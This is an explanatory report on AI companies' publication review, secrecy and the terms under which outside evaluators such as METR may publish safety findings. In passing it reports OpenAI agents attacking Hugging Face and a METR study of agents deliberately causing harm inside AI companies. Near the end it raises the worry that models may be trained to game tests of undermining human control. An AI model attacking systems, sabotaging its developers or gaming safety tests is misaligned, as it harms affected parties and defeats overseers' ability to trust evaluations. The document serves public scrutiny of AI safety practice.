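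That same week, a Google executive promised British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former workers, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). The promise helps people who have already left more than current staff on the old contracts, and a company can change a promise more easily than a contract. A clause can also discourage people even if a court would not uphold it. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* repeats one employee's comment from the Post: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind on 20 October and criticized the company publicly, told Breese that she had been prepared for Google to fire her but that the risk of a lawsuit was different.

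The former employees who risked a legal fight with Google tended to have moral reasons. Liguori objected to Google's work for the Israeli government. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who also left in 2026, wrote on the blog turntrout that Google had sold AI to the military without restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying". Someone whose paper on chatbot security sat in review for six months has a smaller grievance and much less reason to take that risk.

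## What the public record shows about safety research

If stricter publication review had held back a lot of safety research, outsiders might see fewer safety papers, longer delays or milder conclusions. Researchers have counted company papers and graded companies on how much they disclose, but they did not design either measure to test the effect of that review.

### Counting papers and grading disclosure

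In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies.

Credit for each paper was divided among its authors' employers, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper. By this measure, safety made up 16 percent of the companies' generative-AI papers and 12 percent of the universities'. Google DeepMind, which in this count includes the rest of Google, published more safety papers than any of the universities.

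Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This fits the limits Dean reportedly announced in February 2023. But the figures include all generative-AI papers, not just safety papers, and the data end just before the Financial Times report. Strauss and colleagues cite that same report and the lab's turn toward building Gemini to explain DeepMind's decline, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the motive.

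The count also has gaps. The researchers who made it used a public database that held no Anthropic papers, so they collected those from the company's website. They did the same for OpenAI but not for Meta. They noticed that one of OpenAI's best-known papers, with 13,000 citations, seemed to be missing. After they divided the credit, OpenAI had only 64 papers over five years and Anthropic 62, so a few missing papers could change the apparent trend at either company.

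The topics of the papers are better evidence of whether companies avoid embarrassing research. A keyword search found 8 company papers on misinformation and 53 from universities, though the universities had published only a little over twice as many generative-AI papers overall. The gap was much smaller for invented facts and coding errors, which make a product less useful to its buyers, with 24 company papers and 28 from universities. Strauss and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial incentives, which is plausible, but a company can avoid a subject without blocking any papers, by assigning nobody to it. Some subjects are also rare at universities, which don't have a chatbot business to protect. The search found only three university papers on copyright and two from companies.

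*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* grades companies on what they disclose about their main AI models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to publish the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail about their methods for others to reproduce the tests. Seeing test questions in training can inflate a model's safety score, and companies said little about whether this had happened.

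Some of the drop may come from changes to the index rather than greater secrecy, because the 2025 edition added new questions and graded several companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. The index also measures disclosure about products, so a company could score badly and still publish many safety papers. But a paper that reports a safety score without the details needed to check it is less useful to outside researchers, even if it came out on time.

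### How a rising count can hide stricter review

A laboratory can publish more papers while releasing a smaller share of those it finishes. For example, if it releases 450 of 500 finished papers one year and 525 of 750 the next, it publishes 17 percent more, but the share it releases falls from 90 to 70 percent and the number it holds back rises from 50 to 225. DeepMind's reply that it publishes hundreds of papers a year doesn't rule out such a change.

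A drop in publications can also be mistaken for greater secrecy. If the laboratory loses staff, finishes 60 papers and releases 54, it has published 40 percent fewer than in the first year without becoming any more secretive. An outsider can't tell these cases apart without the number of finished papers, which only the company knows. The problem gets worse as AI speeds up research, because a company that finishes more papers can hold back more of them while publishing the same number.

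An embargo is even harder to see in yearly totals. If a laboratory finishes ten papers a month and starts holding each one for six months, it will release nothing new for half a year. After that, it will release ten papers a month again, each six months late. Readers can sometimes guess at a delay when a paper tests models that companies have since replaced, but the researchers may have chosen old models because they were cheap to run.

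### Safety work since April 2025

On 2 April 2025, the day after the Financial Times report, DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. It sets out how the lab hopes to stop people from misusing very capable AI and keep the AI from pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The new rules didn't end DeepMind's safety publishing. But the paper is mainly a plan, and a company has good reason to publish a plan for making its products safe. A paper that found Gemini less safe than a rival would be a much better test of the rules.

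Google and Meta, the two companies whose researchers complained of stricter review, have also let outsiders study their risks and publish some of what they found. Both joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a 2026 study by METR of whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. METR tested internal models and could read the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. According to METR's own account, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

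OpenAI allowed METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, to investigate an embarrassing incident in which OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They published their report in August 2026. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand logs of what the agents did, according to Walker (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic tried to control publication of independent safety audits*. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and its comments led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators said they had marked every omission relevant to their conclusions.

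OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, but it could hardly have kept an attack on another company quiet. Disclosing a serious fault that only its own staff had noticed would be better evidence of what it is willing to publish.

Companies have made some awkward disclosures themselves. After several incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Cotra (2026) mentions both announcements in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

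Anthropic also publishes risk reports on its own models and has METR review them. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that one of these reports did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI speeding up AI research. Among other criticisms, METR said the company's survey of how staff used its models had too small a sample and asked questions that were too coarse. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) added that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, so readers couldn't check much of the evidence behind the dispute.

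The next risk report, from August 2026, allows a rare comparison between a company's public and private statements. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* and reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

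The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the company's doubt about whether the true figure was above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A count of safety papers would miss this kind of change, because the report still came out and only its wording differed.

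### What outside evaluators may publish

Readers know about the private wording because an outside evaluator saw it, so what they can learn depends heavily on what evaluators may publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

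The companies worried most about embedded evaluation, because an evaluator's employee who works inside one company could carry its secrets to another. The measures under discussion were having company staff watch the evaluators as they worked and barring the evaluators from working at two companies at once.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that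 evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts. Anthropic's exception could matter a lot, since a new firm hoping for more work is in a weak position to argue.

Stan and Walker give contradictory accounts of a contract that Reuters saw. Stan writes that it lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Walker writes that contracts already forbid this. Walker's account is more likely to be right, because it fits OpenAI's description of a power to remove confidential material, and companies worried about leaks are unlikely to agree to let evaluators publish such material without their consent.

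On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team of six METR evaluators access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto the team's conclusions. But it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

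Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Because this comes from the company itself, it is unusually direct evidence that commercial secrecy covers facts relevant to safety.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible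 interpretations, and outside scientists can't interpret it for themselves.

A person who knew of earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

A company's formal right to cut text from a report is a poor guide to how much it removes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out two weeks before METR's heavily redacted assessment. This earlier METR review was done under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole text or cut any part, but Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They had worked only from the company's internal risk report, whereas the later team saw far more non-public data. Evaluators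 with deeper access have more confidential information to leave out, so a heavily redacted report may still rest on a better investigation.

Companies can also influence evaluators without editing their reports, because they choose who evaluates them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the company declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften a report before the company asks for changes. METR's blunt review in May suggests that METR, at least, doesn't always do this.

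### Whether commercial secrecy helps safety

Some secrecy might make AI safer even if a company adopts it only to protect its profits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom laid out much of the reasoning in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that sharing safety techniques was plausibly good in both the short and the long run, but that sharing the science and code behind more capable AI might be harmful in the long run because it could narrow the gap between competitors. A developer with a comfortable lead can delay a system to make it safer, but one whose rivals are a week behind may feel that it can't.

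On this view, DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers could do some good if it slows rivals down and the leading company uses the time for safety. Both conditions are doubtful. Researchers who change employers take much of what they know with them, as staff at the top labs told Semafor's Albergotti. A company can also use its lead to win customers instead, although OpenAI and Anthropic did give up some speed in 2026.

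The argument also applies only to research that would help others build more capable AI. It doesn't justify withholding a comparison of two chatbots' safety, or keeping secret the flaws DeepMind researchers found in ChatGPT after OpenAI had fixed them.

But much safety research falls on both sides of Bostrom's line. Strauss and colleagues note that alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend, helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. The METR assessment is even harder to classify, since evidence of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research could also show competitors how to speed up theirs.

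Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues for publishing as much evidence about risk as possible. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so their safety researchers mostly learn from each other's public papers and reports. These researchers need enough detail to try a method on their own models, and Cotra says current documents rarely give it. Outside scientists have different incentives, because they would suffer from a disaster but gain much less than company staff from faster progress. They can judge whether an evaluator did a good job only if they can see the evidence.

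Even METR doesn't fully meet this standard. Its Hugging Face report described the methods but didn't include the prompts or code. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited time will always force some omissions.

A company could often publish a safety test, its results and the conditions under which the model failed while keeping its training methods secret. That would work well for many of the security flaws that Carlini studies, since other researchers can try an attack on a model without knowing how its developer built it. It would work less well for tests of whether a model is trying to undermine human control. Cotra points out that companies report good scores on such tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. To find out, an outside scientist would need many details of the training, which Anthropic counts as commercially sensitive.
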